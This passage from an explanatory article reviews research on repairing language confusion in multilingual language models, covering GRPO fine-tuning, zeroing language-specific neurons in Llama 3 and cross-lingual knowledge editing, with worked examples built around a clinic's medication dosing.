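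SFT mostly taught the multiple-choice format. DCO improved consistency the most when the model chose from a list, but hardly changed the answers Qwen wrote without a list. CM-Align worked well for the mostly English OLMo, and GRPO gave the best written answers in Qwen. All four methods slightly lowered Qwen's accuracy on a harder test of general knowledge, and CM-Align and SFT lowered it the most.

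Von Rad and colleagues also tried further training on parallel text before these methods. The extra training lowered the accuracy of written answers in the trained languages by 7.5 points in OLMo and 8.8 in Qwen. Parallel text may help a model link its languages during initial training, but this result suggests that adding more later can damage its ability to answer questions.

To see what had changed inside OLMo, they checked how highly the model ranked the right answer at each layer before and after GRPO. In a Spanish example, the original model ranked "London" highly in its later layers but never brought *Londres* to the top. After GRPO, *Londres* rose earlier and overtook "London". GRPO seems to have repaired the late failure that Wang and colleagues describe.

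Almost any successful repair would produce similar plots, though. If the model now writes *Londres*, that word must be the top prediction by the last layer, whether training changed the late layers, the early ones or both. The published plots also cover only a few example prompts.

Von Rad and colleagues' analysis of the errors suggests a different main cause. Most of GRPO's gain came from fewer incoherent answers, such as random numbers, the word "what", or mixtures of languages. In languages that use the Latin alphabet, a common error was to give the right answer in English, the clearest sign that the model had failed to change language. GRPO introduced nearly as many of these errors as it removed. Many involved names of people, companies or places, for which the training data often gave the English form as the right answer.

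The neuron counts are hard to interpret as well. Using LAPE, the score for finding language-specific neurons, von Rad and colleagues found 38% more English-specific neurons and 36% fewer Bengali-specific ones after GRPO. They always selected 1% of the neurons and assigned each to one language, so any increase for English had to be offset by decreases for other languages. They associate GRPO with less language specialisation overall, but these counts could equally mean that the model came to rely more on English.

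GRPO therefore makes little use of the diagnosis, and its success is only weak evidence that the diagnosis is correct. A better test would train only the last layers in one copy of the model and only the earlier layers in another. If the main fault is in the last layers, the first copy should improve almost as much as a fully trained model, and the second much less.

### Switching off 100 neurons

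Researchers have had more success with a targeted repair for language confusion. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (Nie, Schmid and Schütze, 2025) studies Llama 3 8B, which often replied in English to prompts in other languages. The paper calls the first token in the wrong language a confusion point.

To test how much that token matters, they replaced it with the one that a version of Llama 3 trained on multilingual conversations would have written, then let the original model continue. On average across 15 languages, the share of replies entirely in the right language rose from 36.5% to 68.9%, which suggests that a single token often determines the language of what follows.

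Nie and colleagues then applied the tuned lens just before the confusion point. English words dominated the early and middle layers in both successful and failed replies. Words in the required language overtook them in the last few layers only in successful replies.

They also searched for the neurons responsible. A neuron's importance for a token w is the increase in the token's log probability when the neuron's contribution v joins the hidden state:

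importance = log p(w | h + A + v) − log p(w | h + A)

For example, if a neuron raises the probability of an English word from 20% to 30%, its importance score is log 1.5, or about 0.41. The most important neurons were mostly in the last layers. But this score measures only direct effects on the output, so it probably favours the last layers wherever the error begins.

Nie and colleagues compared three ways of choosing 100 neurons, out of about 459,000, and set the chosen neurons to zero. The table gives the percentage of lines in the right language.

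| Neurons set to zero | Average of 14 languages | Spanish | Chinese | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7 | 77.2 | 24.0 | 23.5 |
| Most often among the 300 most important | 35.8 | 76.3 | 22.1 | 23.1 |
| Highest total importance | 67.1 | 91.2 | 80.6 | 33.3 |
| Largest fall in importance after multilingual training | 77.8 | 92.2 | 89.4 | 40.3 |

The neurons in the second row were repeatedly important at confusion points, but switching them off brought no improvement, so a diagnosis based on importance can pick out neurons whose removal doesn't help. These neurons may raise the scores of English words and their equivalents by similar amounts, in which case removing them would leave the ranking unchanged.

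The most effective method found the neurons to edit by comparing the faulty model with one that multilingual training had already repaired. This comparison helps explain the fault, but it is less useful to a developer who has no repaired model. A developer who has one could use it instead of editing the faulty model, since it produces about 98% of lines in the right language. The edited model comes close to that rate in Portuguese and Italian, but not in Japanese or Korean.

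Side effects were small on average but larger in some languages. Accuracy on textual entailment, where guessing gives about 33%, fell from 46.4% to 44.9%. It fell from 46% to 37% in Vietnamese and from 37% to 30% in Russian, but rose from 46% to 52% in Turkish. Accuracy at judging whether reviews were positive barely changed. Nie and colleagues chose a separate set of neurons for each language, so these figures don't show how a repair for Chinese would affect Arabic.

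Nie and colleagues sought only to change the language of a reply, a narrower goal than improving task performance, which Mondal and colleagues had tried and failed to do. Nie and colleagues' method would be risky for the clinic. An importance score for *once* would pick out neurons that make that token more likely, whether it means "once" in English or "eleven" in Spanish, so zeroing them could stop the model from correctly writing *a las once* ("at eleven o'clock").

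### Editing a fact in one language

If a model gives the wrong maximum dose for a medicine, a developer could try to change that one fact in the weights. Researchers call this knowledge editing. Common editors such as ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit treat an MLP as an associative memory that maps a key to a value. Here, the key is a list of activations produced by the medicine's name, and the value makes certain answers more likely.

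In its simplest form, an edit changes the MLP's output matrix W so that the key k produces a new value v:

W′ = W + (v − Wk)uᵀ, where u·k = 1

For any other key k′, the output changes by (u·k′)(v − Wk). If the English key and u are both (1, 0), the output for a Spanish key of (0.8, 0.6) for the same medicine changes by 80% as much as the English output. The output for a Korean key of (0, 1) doesn't change, so the Korean answer stays wrong.

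The same overlap can cause damage. If the key for an unrelated medicine is (0.6, 0.8), it receives 60% of a change not meant for it. The developer can protect that medicine by setting u to (1, −0.75), whose dot product is 0 with the medicine's key and still 1 with the English key. But the Spanish key now receives only 35% of the change. With thousands of dimensions, the developer has more room to protect some keys while still changing others, though some conflict may remain.

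Edits in real models often transfer poorly between languages. *CLM-Bench* (2026) reports that edits in Chinese and English have largely independent effects, because the changes for the two languages point in nearly orthogonal directions. Combining edits in both languages worked better. *CLM-Bench* also criticises tests that only translate facts from one language, and includes facts tied to particular cultures.

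Other results are more encouraging. *Mitigating Negative Interference in Multilingual Sequential Knowledge Editing through Null-Space Constraints* (2025) introduces LangEdit, which restricts edits much as the second choice of u does above, to limit the damage from editing facts in several languages one after another. In one test, the researchers edited the model in English to associate Carl Sagan with the BBC, then asked in Spanish where he had worked. They found that edits could carry over to languages in which they had not been made.

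An answer such as "BBC" is an easy case because it is spelled the same in English and Spanish. If the new answer were "London", an edit that made the English word more likely would still depend on the later layers to produce *Londres*. Wang and colleagues found errors at that step, so the edit could change the model's answer to the Spanish question but leave it wrong or in English.

*Edit Once, Update Everywhere* (2025) reports better transfer with a method called X-KDE. After English edits to Llama-2-chat 7B, X-KDE performed 6.76% better on average than an earlier method, LTE. It also did better on portability, which tests whether the model can use the edited fact in related questions. Portability matters for the clinic because a model that states the right maximum dose but calculates with the old one is still dangerous.

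Whether a correction should transfer to other languages depends on the error. A correction to a medicine's maximum dose should reach every language. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* (2026) warns that a safety correction might work in one language and fail in another, and recommends testing every language in which people use the model. But a correction that stops the model from writing *once* for "once a day" should affect only Spanish.

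Less is known about what else an edit changes. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks* leaves effects on grammar and language use to future work. Harrasse and colleagues found that further training on German also changed Arabic features. This is a reason to check unrelated languages too, although an edit to one fact is much smaller than a new round of training.

### The best place to intervene

Causal tracing, a form of activation patching, is used to identify the layers that are important for a fact. In 2023, Hase and colleagues found that these layers were a poor guide to where editing the fact worked best. *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing* gives a similar caution about newer multilingual work, noting that the layers an editing method changes need not be those where the model retrieves the fact.

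Repairs that don't edit stored facts can also work best away from the layer where the fault appears. Lu and colleagues found that non-English prompts fell behind English ones around layer 16, where the word for the type of fact, such as "religion", should reach the last token. Their recall vector worked best at layer 3, well before the problem became visible.

An edit to a later layer can correct an error that arose in an earlier one, because the hidden state is a running total of what the layers add. Suppose a head in layer 10 adds 2 to the lead of *once* over *una*, and the rest of the network adds −1.8, which gives a final lead of 0.2. An edit in layer 20 that subtracts 1 changes the lead to −0.8, so the model outputs *una* even though the head that caused the error is unchanged.

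The two repairs could behave differently on other sentences. In a paraphrase, the head might add 4, so subtracting 1 would no longer be enough. In a sentence about an appointment at eleven o'clock, the edit in layer 20 might remove a correct *once*. Correcting the head might work better in both cases, provided the head has no other useful function.

The engineer could test this by making changes of the same size at the suspected head and at several other places, adjusting each until it corrects the original sentence. She would compare them on paraphrases, on correct uses of *once*, and on prescriptions in other languages. If the change at the head did clearly better, that would support her diagnosis. If all the changes did equally well, she could still use one to correct the dose, but she would not have learned where the error came from.
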